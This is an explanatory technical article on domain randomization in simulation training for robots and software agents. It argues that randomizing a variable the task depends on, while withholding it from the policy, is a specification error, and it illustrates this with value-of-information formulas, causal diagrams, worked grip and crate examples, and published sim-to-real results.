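# Randomizing a variable the task depends on as a specification error

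## How randomized training works

Domain randomization is a method of training robots, and more recently software agents, in simulation. The designer simulates the robot and its surroundings, chooses properties such as the mass of an object, the friction of the floor or the colour of a wall, and has the simulator change them at random, usually at the start of each practice attempt. No simulator reproduces the real world exactly, but behaviour that works across all these variations is more likely to work there too.

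Randomization can also backfire when the task depends on the randomized variable. A robot loses nothing by learning to ignore the color of the light when it grips a cup, because the right grip is the same under yellow light as under white. But the right force for pushing a crate depends on the crate's weight. If a designer randomizes the weight and gives the robot no way to find it out, the robot has to learn a single way of pushing for every crate. This is a specification error because the designer has set up training for a different task from the one they wanted, and longer training does not correct it.

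### Policies, episodes and the gap to reality

Here, a simulator is a program that takes a robot's current state and a motor command and computes the robot's next state and sensor readings. A policy is the learned rule, nearly always a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its actions. Training is divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a time limit or a failure. The designer's reward function assigns a number to every step, and the sum of those numbers over an episode is its return. Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one so that they count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase its expected return.

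Engineers train robots in simulation because a simulated fall does no damage and because a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025). But most simulators model the world inaccurately. They treat bodies as perfectly rigid, simplify contact and friction, and leave out battery drain. The paper distinguishes the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in return when one policy runs in both. A policy can earn a high return in simulation by exploiting an error in the physics and then fail on the real robot.

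Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then using it on a real machine. The simulator can be inexact as long as the policy still works on the real machine, and randomization is one way to train such a policy.

### Origin and present use

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, flew a real quadrotor through indoor hallways using a policy trained only on rendered images with random textures, lighting and furniture. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a model on crude synthetic pictures and used it to locate objects on a real table to within about 1.5 cm. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, reality may appear to the model as "just another variation". Later that year, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*,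 randomized the simulator's physics to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Antonova and colleagues had already randomized friction and delay for a tool-pivoting task.

Nearly ten years on, the method is routine. *SHOES* (2026) calls it a standard recipe for legged robots, and *FADA* (2026) calls it standard for humanoids. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) still treats it as the foundational approach to transfer with no training on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) lists uses on drones, underwater vehicles and overhead cranes, and adds car powertrains. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the recipe to AI agents that call software tools, replacing noisy sensors and slippery floors with noisy text, failed calls and distracting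 tools. These summaries agree, but they come from research groups with a stake in the method, and none of them is a count of projects.

### An average over many simulators

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one simulator. Domain randomization puts a family of simulators in its place. Let $\mu$ stand for the list of properties that the designer varies, and $\rho$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Write $J(\pi, \mu)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the simulator with properties $\mu$. Training, as Peng and colleagues set it up, looks for the policy with the highest average of $J$ over the draws:

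$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big], \qquad J(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} \,\big|\, \pi, \mu\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, so the sum is the episode's return. Both the policy and the simulator can involve chance, so the inner expectation, which defines $J$, averages over the episodes the policy might produce for a fixed $\mu$. The outer expectation averages over the draws of $\mu$. In *Distilled Domain Randomization*, Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues (2021) identify the outer expectation as the key difference from the standard problem. In their method, as in most, the user fixes the distribution of $\mu$ beforehand.

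The maximization over $\pi$ is outside both averages, so training must use the same policy for all values of $\mu$ and cannot pick one for light objects and another for heavy ones. That policy can still act differently from one episode to the next, but only based on something it observes.

The distribution also sets how much each case counts. Suppose one policy gets a return of 90 with a light load and 30 with a heavy one, while a second gets 65 with either. If the two loads are equally likely, the first policy averages 60, so training favors the second. If four draws in five are light, the first averages 78 and training favors it instead, even though the robot and the task are the same.

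In practice the optimizer does not reach the exact maximum, so the choice of distribution also affects how well the agent learns. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength could lie anywhere between 8 and 20. Agents trained only on weak engines, from 8 to 11, generalized better over the whole interval than agents trained on uniform draws from all of it. No agent could score higher on the uniform average than one that exactly maximized it, so such a result reflects the difficulty of learning from a mixture of easy and hard cases. Mehta and colleagues also complain that engineers mostly adjust their ranges by trial and error after a transfer has failed, without learning why it failed.

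### One pass through the loop

The puck-pushing system of Peng and colleagues shows what the formula amounts to in a running program.

1. The program draws a target position for the puck and a fresh set of physical parameters, 95 numbers in all. Among them are the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg; the real puck weighs about 0.2 kg), its friction (0.1 to 5), the height of the table and the mass of each link in the arm, from a quarter of its nominal value to four times that value.
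2. The policy controls the simulated arm for 100 steps, roughly four seconds. Each step earns 0 if the puck lies within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.
3. The program stores the whole episode together with the parameters that governed it.
4. It then takes stored episodes back out, in batches of 128. With probability 0.8 it swaps the original target for one derived from where the puck actually went and recomputes the rewards, so that failed attempts also teach something.
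5. It updates two networks. One, the critic, estimates the return to come; the other is the policy, which the program nudges towards actions that the critic rates higher.

The loop ran for about 8,000 updates and 100 million simulated steps, which took some eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

In step 5, the critic receives the true physical parameters as input, but the policy does not. The critic can use them because it runs only in simulation, whereas the policy has to run on a real arm, where values such as the friction coefficient are unavailable.

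Most parameters stay fixed within an episode, but sensor noise changes at every step, and so does the time between actions, because the program adds a random delay averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds. When a mass stays constant for four seconds, a policy with memory can use the evidence of it in the puck's motion. Some current software keeps the physics fixed for much longer. *Domain randomization*, a documentation page for the robot simulator Genesis World, recommends setting masses and friction once, at the start of the run, and redrawing only start positions and commands at each episode. Each parallel copy of the robot then keeps the same body throughout, and the outer average is taken over as many bodies as there are copies.

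### Dynamics and appearance

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) sets out the usual division of randomization into two kinds, dynamics and appearance. Dynamics randomization varies physical properties such as mass, joint friction and contact forces, which changes how one simulated state leads to the next. Delay belongs here too, since it changes when a command takes effect. Appearance (or visual) randomization varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, which changes the camera image but not the motion.

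Tobin and colleagues randomized appearance almost as far as possible. Every object, the table, the floor and the robot itself received a random flat colour, gradient or chequered pattern, and the camera position, the number of lights and the clutter on the table changed from picture to picture. Because an object's colour varied freely, the detector had only size and shape to go by. (The detector estimated positions, so its training minimized average error over random scenes, whereas a policy's training maximizes average return.) *VLK* (2026) reports that randomizing both camera and lighting raised a humanoid's success at walking in a simulated laboratory, under disturbed lighting and camera settings, from 41% to 90%. Nearly all the gain came from the lighting, since randomizing it alone gave 87%, while randomizing the camera alone gave 48%.

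Peng and colleagues tested randomized dynamics on the real arm. A network without memory failed all 10 trials when trained on one fixed simulator, but succeeded in about two thirds of 12 trials when trained with randomization. They also trained versions of their best network, which has memory, with one property at a time held fixed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses, to 48% with fixed puck friction and to 25% without sensor noise. Each figure rests on between 12 and 28 trials, so the ordering is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of that size.

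Projects now mix the two kinds. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), on a legged robot that explores mazes, randomizes trunk mass, foot size, joint damping, gravity, ground friction and motor strength. It also delays the robot's terrain readings by up to 60 milliseconds and pushes the robot at up to 0.3 metres per second.

### A configuration for a walking robot

A few lines in a settings file control much of this. The lines below apply to the Go2, a four-legged robot, on rough ground. They come from UniLab's *Domain Randomization for Real-World Transfer*, a guide to a robot-learning toolkit.

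| Setting | What it makes the simulator do |
|---|---|
| `randomize_base_mass: true` | Vary the mass of the robot's trunk |
| `added_mass_range: [-1.0, 3.0]` | Draw a number between −1 and 3 and add it to the trunk's mass |
| `random_com: true` | Shift the centre of mass, as a lopsided load would |
| `randomize_kp: true`, with `kp_multiplier_range: [0.5, 2.0]` | Multiply by between a half and two the strength with which each joint pulls towards its commanded angle |
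| `randomize_kd: true`, with `kd_multiplier_range: [0.5, 2.0]` | Do the same to the damping that slows each joint |
| `push_robots: true`, with `push_interval: 625` | Shove the robot at regular intervals |

The file gives no units. If the masses are in kilograms, as is usual, the simulated trunks range from one kilogram lighter than the model's to three kilograms heavier. Allowing more added weight than removed weight makes sense for a robot that will carry things. The push interval is presumably measured in simulation steps.

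A randomization range is an interval, such as `[-1.0, 3.0]`, together with an easily overlooked rule for drawing values from it. Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework built on the simulator Isaac Sim, has a function that randomizes a body's mass by adding to it, scaling it or replacing it, using a number drawn from a uniform, log-uniform or Gaussian distribution. Peng and colleagues draw puck friction log-uniformly between 0.1 and 5, so half of all draws fall below about 0.7. Uniform draws from the same interval would have a median of 2.55, and training would concentrate on much stickier pucks.

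### What a range specifies

By choosing the mass setting above, the designer asks for a policy that earns a good average return across trunk masses in that interval. The file doesn't specify whether the robot should walk the same way under every load or brace itself under a heavy one. Training favours whichever behaviour earns the higher average return, given what the policy can observe.

Researchers have used randomization both to make networks ignore a property and to make them use it. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes the first aim. An image depends on a relevant property $x$, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant property $e$, such as its texture, and the network must predict a label $y$. Training minimizes the prediction error averaged over random draws of $e$. If $y$ is independent of $e$, this pushes the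 network to ignore $e$. The designer has to know in advance that the task meets this condition, because drawing $e$ at random does not make it true. For example, a cup's position does not depend on its glaze, whether or not the glazes are randomized. If the right answer does depend on $e$, and the image shows $e$, minimizing the same average pushes the network to use $e$.

Peng and colleagues varied the puck's mass so that the policy would learn to adjust to it. They write that pushing depends strongly on mass and friction, so a policy needs some way to infer them. The code that samples a puck's mass could be identical to the code that samples a wall's colour. Genesis World promises behaviour that "does not depend on any single set of values", which could describe either a policy that ignores mass or one that adapts to it.

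The usual advice on choosing ranges does not remove the ambiguity. Genesis World recommends randomizing what you cannot measure, with the range centred on your best estimate and wide enough to cover your uncertainty. This is sensible, but a wide range reflects only the designer's uncertainty before the robot runs, not whether the robot can find out the value itself. The robot may be able to find out the weight of its load by taking a few steps with it, or it may have neither the sensors nor the memory to do so.

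Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lecture notes that he drafted with substantial help from GPT, warns that implausible combinations of parameters can "teach the wrong invariances". UniLab advises engineers to vary the ranges again after training and to treat a sharp drop in performance as evidence that a range "changed the task contract", meaning that the policy now faces a different task rather than more varied conditions for the same one. That check comes after training. To catch the mistake beforehand, the designer has to ask, for each variable, whether the best action changes with its value.

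## When a randomized variable is one the task needs

### Whether the best action changes

In an invented example, a robot has to lift an object that is equally likely to be light or heavy, and it can grip in three ways. A gentle grip earns a reward of 10 on a light object and 0 on a heavy one, which slips. A firm grip earns 0 on a light object, which breaks, and 10 on a heavy one. A medium grip earns 6 on both. The best grip depends on the weight, so the weight is a needed variable. A variable that never changes the best action, such as the colour of the table, is a nuisance variable.

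A variable is defined as needed if, for some history, the best action differs between two values the variable could still have. A history is everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode, except any direct reading of the variable.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, define the opposite property, which they call policy irrelevance. Write $Q^*(h, \mu, a)$ for the return to expect from taking action $a$ after history $h$, when the variable has the value $\mu$ and every later action is the best available. The variable is irrelevant at $h$ if

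$$\exists a\ \ \forall \mu\ \ \forall a' :\quad Q^*(h, \mu, a) \ \ge\ Q^*(h, \mu, a')$$

In words, some single action is best for every value. A needed variable fails this condition for at least one history.

The formula also covers ties. If the medium grip scored 10 on both objects, it would tie with the gentle grip on the light one and with the firm grip on the heavy one. The robot could then use the medium grip every time and lose nothing, so the weight would not be needed. With three or more weights, each pair might share a best grip even though no grip is best for all of them. The weight is needed in that case, but comparing the weights two at a time would not show it.

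The words "for some history" matter because a variable can be irrelevant for most of an episode. Jong and Stone tested their definition on a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger on a grid and drive to a destination. They trained 25 learners and compared the learned action values statistically. While the passenger was waiting at one corner, the destination made no difference to the best move on any square. Once the passenger was aboard, it mattered on all but four squares, where driving north was a best move whatever the destination. A designer who looked only at the drive to the pick-up would have wrongly concluded that the destination was irrelevant. Similarly, an object's weight hardly affects how a robot should reach for it but greatly affects how the robot should grip it.

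Whether a variable is needed also depends on what else the policy observes. Jong and Stone point out that if you duplicate a relevant variable, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the two together are still relevant. Suppose the gripping robot receives both the object's weight and a reading from a scale. A designer who tests the inputs one at a time will find that the robot can work without either one, and may then mistakenly remove both.

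### How much the missing information costs

The definition gives a yes or a no. The value of information, an idea that Howard introduced in 1966, gives an amount. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define it as the best expected utility when the agent can observe a variable, minus the best when it cannot. For a policy trained over randomized simulators, this is the informed policy's expected return minus the blind policy's:

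$$\text{VoI} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \mu)\Big] \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{blind}}} \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big]$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{blind}}$ is the set of policies that neither observe $\mu$ nor have the memory to infer it. The second term is the training objective for domain randomization, restricted to blind policies. In the first term, the maximization is inside the average, so the informed policy can act differently for each value of $\mu$.

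In the grip example, the informed policy grips light objects gently and heavy ones firmly, and earns 10 every time. A blind policy that always grips gently averages 5, and so does one that always grips firmly or that picks between the two at random. The medium grip earns 6, so the best blind policy uses it, and knowing the weight is worth 10 − 6 = 4. (The amount depends on the equal chances, and other frequencies would change it.)

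The value of information is never negative, since a policy can always ignore the information. It can be zero even for a variable the task needs. If a crate's weight affects how to push it, but the fastest route goes around the crate, then the weight matters only after histories that a good policy avoids. The value can also be positive but too small to matter in practice. An engineer can therefore use the definition to find candidate variables and the formula to decide which of them are worth working on.

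Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, call an observation material when its value of information is strictly positive. In their simplest case, an agent earns 1 for correctly calling a coin flip and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

These amounts are in units of reward, so they are hard to use if the designer has not settled the reward function. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, instead divide the informed policy's return by the blind policy's and look for the largest value of this ratio over all nonnegative payoffs. In their example, a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. The same limit holds for two weights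 and any set of grips, because a blind policy can always pick the grip that suits whichever weight contributes more to the informed policy's average, and so earn at least half as much. With the payoffs above, the ratio is 10/6, or about 1.7, and without the medium grip it would be exactly 2.

The ratio has drawbacks for robotics. Many reward functions include penalties, such as the −1 per step in the puck-pushing task of Peng and colleagues. Adding a constant to make the rewards nonnegative changes the ratio, although it does not change the difference if episodes have a fixed length. Berker and colleagues also prove that computing the largest ratio is NP-complete for problems with many steps, so no known method computes it efficiently in general.

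### Irrelevance in state abstraction

Researchers on state abstraction came to the same question from a different direction. They wanted to shrink a learning problem by dropping details, and had to know which details a learner could safely do without. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five standards of irrelevance. The same researchers restate them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, along with what each one guarantees. From the strictest to the loosest:

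| What has to stay the same when the ignored detail changes | Is the best policy for the smaller problem also best for the full one? |
|---|---|
| The rewards and the chances of each next state | Yes |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action, if all later actions are optimal | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

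The test for a needed variable uses the loosest standard, which is also Jong and Stone's, and they give a small example of how it can fail. An agent acts twice. On its first move it can take a reward of 1 and reach a state where it can get at most 1 more, or take nothing and reach a state where it can get 3. The same second action is optimal in both states, so by the loosest standard the agent can ignore which one it is in. But a learner that treats the two states as one can't distinguish their rewards, so it takes the immediate 1 and ends with 2 instead of 3.

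This doesn't undermine the test for most randomized parameters. In the example, the agent's first move determines the detail it ignores, whereas a friction coefficient drawn at the start of an episode stays fixed whatever the robot does. If one policy is best for every such coefficient, it also has the highest average return, so an agent that cannot see the coefficient loses no return by following it. Learning can still go wrong, because an algorithm that estimates returns may estimate them badly when it cannot see the friction. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still work under the loosest standard. The estimation problem also helps explain why Peng and colleagues gave the physical parameters to their critic, which predicts returns.

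The stricter standards are a poor guide to what information a robot needs. A slippery floor may lower the return of every gait without changing which gait is best. Friction is then a nuisance variable for that robot, even though the value of the best action depends on it. A drop in return when a variable changes is therefore weak evidence that the policy needed information about that variable.

A detail that satisfies the strictest standard can still affect the value of an action if the policy itself reacts to the detail. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample of this kind, which qualifies the classic result by Li and colleagues that such a detail has no effect on the value of any action under any policy. For example, if two states differ only in their wallpaper and a policy turns left when it sees stripes, the wallpaper affects how well that policy does,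 even though it has no effect on the rewards or the motion. Randomizing a true nuisance is useful because it trains the policy out of such reactions.

### Reading the need off a causal diagram

A designer can sometimes rule out a variable before training, using only a diagram of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent utility (the reward), and the rest represent facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes that fact before it acts.

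For an agent that makes one decision, $D$, the criterion for a variable $X$ that the decision does not affect goes as follows.

1. Add an arrow from $X$ to $D$, as if the agent could observe $X$.
2. Treat $D$ and all the agent's other observations as known.
3. Check whether any path still connects $X$ to a utility node that $D$ can affect. A known node in the middle of a path normally blocks it. The exception is a node where two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the path unless that node, or something further downstream of it, is known.
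4. If every path is blocked, $X$ has no value of information, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If some path is open, there are probabilities and rewards for which $X$ does have value.

In symbols, $X$ is worthless to the agent if

$$X \perp U^D \;\big|\; \big(\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}\big) \setminus \{X\}$$

where $U^D$ stands for the utility nodes downstream of the decision, $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ for the agent's observations, and $\perp$ for the absence of an open path. Everitt and colleagues proved that no criterion based on the diagram alone can rule out more variables than this one.

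For example, a robot might have to choose how hard to push a puck. The puck's mass affects its motion, which determines the reward. The robot observes nothing on that path before it pushes, so the path is open and the mass may be worth knowing. If the robot receives the puck's position as numbers, the colour of the wall has no effect except through the arrow added from it to the decision, so the criterion rules out any value in knowing the colour.

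The answer changes when the robot uses a camera. Wall colour and puck position both affect the image, so their arrows meet there. Because the robot observes the image, a path opens from the colour through the image and the position to the reward. A robot that knows the wall is white can better judge whether a pale patch in the picture is puck or wall. If the puck is always plainly visible, knowing the colour doesn't help, but the diagram cannot show this because it contains no numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores the strength of each effect and that the user has to know the causal structure. Having to know the structure is a less serious limit in a simulator, where the designer can read it from the code. Because the method ignores the strength of effects, an open path only gives a reason to estimate the value of information.

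Robots make many decisions in a row, and Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the criterion to several decisions, provided that an agent can always choose its best rule for one decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its observations and actions meets this condition. A network without memory that faces a hidden mass generally does not, because a puck's speed is evidence of its mass only when combined with how hard the robot pushed, and the network keeps no record of the push. Carey and colleagues describe a stronger criterion for agents that forget, but it is still an open problem whether that criterion finds every variable that a diagram can rule out.

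### Varying, withholding and breaking a cue

A line such as `randomize_base_mass: true` makes the mass vary. Whether the mistake follows depends on two further choices, which the designer usually makes elsewhere in the code. One is whether to withhold the variable, by leaving it out of the policy's inputs. The other is whether to break its link with cues, the observable features that would otherwise reveal it. For the grip example, the choices combine like this:

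| Weight during training | Does the policy receive the weight? | Does a visible cue reveal the weight? | Best average return in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always light | No | No | 10 |
| Light or heavy | Yes | No | 10 |
| Light or heavy | No | Yes | 10 |
| Light or heavy | No | No | 6 |

In training, the average score falls by 4 only when the weight varies and the policy cannot tell which weight it faces. The table leaves out policies that could find the weight by experiment, for example with a test lift. The 10 in the top row is misleading, because a robot trained only on light objects will grip everything gently and average 5 once half the objects are heavy.

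Withholding a variable is easily confused with breaking its cues. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. The model does not receive the applicant's race, and knowing it would not improve predictions that already use the school. But an optimal predictor can still respond to race through the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs, that response disappears, and knowing the applicant's race could then improve the model's predictions.

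The surviving cue is a problem for the university because it wants the model to ignore race, but a cue like this may be a robot policy's only source of information about a variable it needs. A robot that never receives an object's weight may still grip well because heavy objects carry a coloured label. If someone then randomizes the colours to make the vision system more robust, the policy loses that information and moves from the third row of the table to the fourth, even though nobody has changed the weight setting.

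*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) defines a context as a quantity that stays constant through an episode and affects rewards or motion. If the agent sees the context and everything else relevant, the problem is a Markov decision process, and some policy without memory is optimal. If the context is hidden, the problem is partially observed, and a policy may need memory to do well. Ghosh and colleagues write that methods such as domain randomization "effectively introduce partial observability".

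They also show that a policy can be unable to use information that is present in its inputs. Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where they are, or look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot has learned to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better in a new zoo. So adding a variable to a policy's inputs achieves the informed policy's return only if the policy learns to read the variable and still reads it correctly under new conditions.

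### When it is not an error

Randomizing a variable the task needs is often right. If the real robot has a scale and training includes its reading, the robot should practise on every weight it will meet. The same is true of a policy with enough memory to work out the weight from experience.

Randomizing the variable can also be right when the robot has no way to find out its value. Suppose nobody can fit a scale to the gripper. Then no policy can average 10 on the real machine, and the useful comparison is between the blind policies. Training on light objects alone produces the gentle grip, which averages 5 on the real mixture, while training on both weights produces the medium grip, which averages 6. Randomization gains a point, and the designer can accept the remaining 4-point shortfall as the result of having no sensor. A sensor could add at most those 4 points per lift, so if a scale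 costs more than they are worth, the blind policy is the better choice.

In such cases the randomization range has to resemble the conditions of use. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. A training program that favors difficult cases will include a lot of ice, and the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather. Jiang and colleagues show that changing how often each condition occurs, without excluding any, alters the best policy only where the history leaves the condition uncertain. Extra practice on ice therefore doesn't harm the car's driving on dry roads if it can tell whether there is ice, but otherwise its speed depends on how common ice was in training. Including ice in training as often as it really occurs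 corrects the bias, but they warn that the car may then see too little ice to learn to drive on it safely.

Randomizing a variable is an error when the designer wants behaviour that depends on it, the robot could reasonably have been given its value, and the training set-up withholds that value. Randomizing mass over a given range is therefore a mistake if the robot has a scale that the programmer forgot to connect, but a sound choice if the robot has no scale.

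The opposite mistake is to leave a misleading cue fixed. In the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Varying the coin's position during training helps because the agent can see the coin and learn to follow it, but a robot that cannot sense an object's weight cannot learn to adjust to it by practising on more weights.

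## What a policy does when it cannot tell the variable's value

A robot that practises on both light and heavy objects but cannot tell them apart still has to choose a grip. It learns the grip with the highest average reward over the objects the simulator draws. That grip may suit one weight and fail on the other, or be a compromise that is best for neither.

### The action with the best average

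For a task with a single decision, the best blind policy takes the action

$$a_{\text{blind}} \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{\mu} \rho(\mu)\, R(a, \mu)$$

where $R(a, \mu)$ is the reward for action $a$ when the variable has the value $\mu$, and $\rho(\mu)$ is how often training draws that value. The weights in this sum come from the randomization range.

In the grip example, let $p$ be the share of heavy objects in training. On average, the gentle grip earns $10(1-p)$, the firm grip earns $10p$, and the medium grip earns 6 regardless of $p$. The medium grip is therefore best only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4 the policy always grips gently, and above 0.6 it always grips firmly.

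The best choice is not always a compromise. If the medium grip earned 4 instead of 6, it would never be best, because at any share of heavy objects either the gentle or the firm grip averages at least 5. The blind policy would then use whichever of those two grips averages more at that share.

Suppose nine in ten training objects are heavy. The policy grips everything firmly, averages 9 and breaks every light object. If it is then used in a warehouse where only one object in ten is heavy, it averages 1, while a policy that always gripped gently would average 9. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures.

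| Share of heavy objects in training | Grip the policy learns | Average where 1 in 10 is heavy | Average where half are heavy | Average where 9 in 10 are heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Gentle | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Half | Medium | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 in 10 | Firm | 1 | 5 | 9 |

This is hard to see from the training score. With equal shares, the blind policy averages 6 out of a possible 10, and the 4-point gap might prompt a designer to look for the cause. With nine heavy objects in ten, the policy is more fragile but averages 9, so the value of information over the training mixture is only 1.

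The same averaging can hide violations of a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) considers training that maximizes average return while keeping an average cost, such as the number of collisions, within a fixed budget. According to the paper, the average cost in training may understate the cost on the real machine because simulators are inexact, and also because averaging can mislead even if every simulator is perfect. Suppose the designer of the gripping robot counts a cost of 1 for each object the robot breaks or drops and allows an average of 0.1. The firm grip meets that limit when nine training objects in ten are heavy, because it damages only the light one. On a shelf of light objects, it damages every object, which is ten times the permitted rate.

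### Why blind policies are often cautious

Most robot actions are matters of degree, and a blind policy can then settle anywhere along a scale. Suppose that a robot pushes three kinds of crate, all equally common, and that the right force is 10 newtons for the first, 20 for the second and 60 for the third. The penalty for a push is the square of its distance from the right force. If $a^*(\mu)$ is the right force for crate $\mu$, the average penalty for pushing with force $a$ is

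$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - a^*(\mu))^2\big] \;=\; \big(a - \mathbb{E}[a^*(\mu)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(a^*(\mu)\big)$$

The first term disappears when the robot pushes with the mean of the right forces, 30 newtons, which is right for none of the crates. The variance remains whatever the robot does, and it equals the value of information for this task. It grows with the square of the spread, so doubling the distances between the right forces quadruples the loss. In a task like this, a range that is slightly too wide adds little loss, but one that is far too wide adds a lot.

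The squared penalty treats pushing too hard and pushing too softly alike. Many real tasks aren't symmetric in this way. A walking robot loses a little reward by going slowly and nearly all of it by falling over. Suppose each floor has a top safe speed, spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres per second. The robot's reward equals its speed if it stays within the limit, but if it exceeds the limit, it falls and gets nothing. At 1 metre per second it never falls and its reward is 1. At any higher speed $v$ up to 2, it stays up on a fraction $2 - v$ of the floors and averages $v(2 - v)$, which is less than 1. The best blind policy is therefore to walk at 1 metre per second, the limit for the most slippery floor, on every floor. An informed policy would walk at each floor's limit and average 1.5.

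A wider range doesn't necessarily make the robot more careful. If the safe speeds run from 0 to 2 metres per second, a robot walking at speed $v$ averages $v(1 - v/2)$. This is highest at $v = 1$, so the robot walks as fast as before and falls on half the floors. Slowing to 0.5 would cut the falls to a quarter of the floors but reduce the average from 0.5 to 0.375. Engineers often call policies trained with wide ranges conservative, and the arithmetic shows why that is common. But training maximizes an average, and sometimes the policy with the best average fails in the hardest cases.

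### Speed lost by a trotting robot

The value of information, which the previous section defined as a difference between two averages, is also an average of separate losses, one for each value of the variable:

$$\text{VoI} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \mu) \;-\; J(\pi_{\text{blind}}, \mu)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{blind}}$ is the best blind policy. A laboratory with one robot measures roughly one of these losses when it compares a policy trained for that robot with a policy trained over a range of robots.

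Xie, Da and colleagues made such a comparison in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), when research groups disagreed about whether legged robots needed randomized dynamics. They trained a small network to control the Laikago, a four-legged robot. The network received the robot's current posture and velocities and an operator's commands, but no history and none of the randomized properties, so it was close to a blind policy. The robot's top trotting speed was 0.9 metres per second with randomized dynamics, while without them it was 1.1, both in simulation and on the real robot.

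The robot gained little in return for the lost speed, because randomization mostly prepared it for conditions that it would not meet or could already handle. For their randomized policies, Xie and colleagues list ranges of 80% to 120% of the default mass and 0 to 20 milliseconds of delay. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the real value, and the real robot's delay is usually under 4 milliseconds. A trotting policy trained without randomization already stayed upright on the real robot with 10 kg of bricks on its back or with 16 milliseconds of added delay.

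The formula measures loss of return, but the 0.2 metres per second is a loss of top speed, so this figure shows only that randomization reduced performance at that one robot's values. Xie and colleagues did not train an informed policy, so their results don't show how much of the lost speed the robot could recover if the policy were given the robot's mass and delay. Some of the loss may come from poorer learning, since a mixture of simulators is harder to train on than a single one.

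A second set of policies shows a different tradeoff. These policies made the robot pace, moving both legs on one side together, and had no measurement of the body's velocity. Randomization raised the longest delay they could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but it lowered the greatest extra load they could carry from 18 to 9 kg and the strongest sideways push they could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. The drop in load is surprising because mass was one of the randomized properties. Xie and colleagues blame these losses on the unneeded tolerance of delay. One plausible mechanism is that a policy has to correct its balance more gently when it can't tell whether its last command has taken effect. Each figure is a mean over only three trained policies, and the randomized ones varied a lot.

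All these pacing policies failed on the real robot, with or without randomization. They could not control the body's sideways drift, and the robot often fell over. Xie and colleagues then added sideways pushes to the training, but this did not make up for the missing velocity measurement, and the robot still fell in much the same way.

Xie and colleagues conclude that designers should randomize only the "parameters that matter", meaning those whose errors in the simulator make a policy fail on the real machine. Their example is delay. Policies trained without random delay failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, but a policy trained with only delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, still worked at 32 milliseconds. That difference could determine whether a policy works on a robot with a slow control loop.

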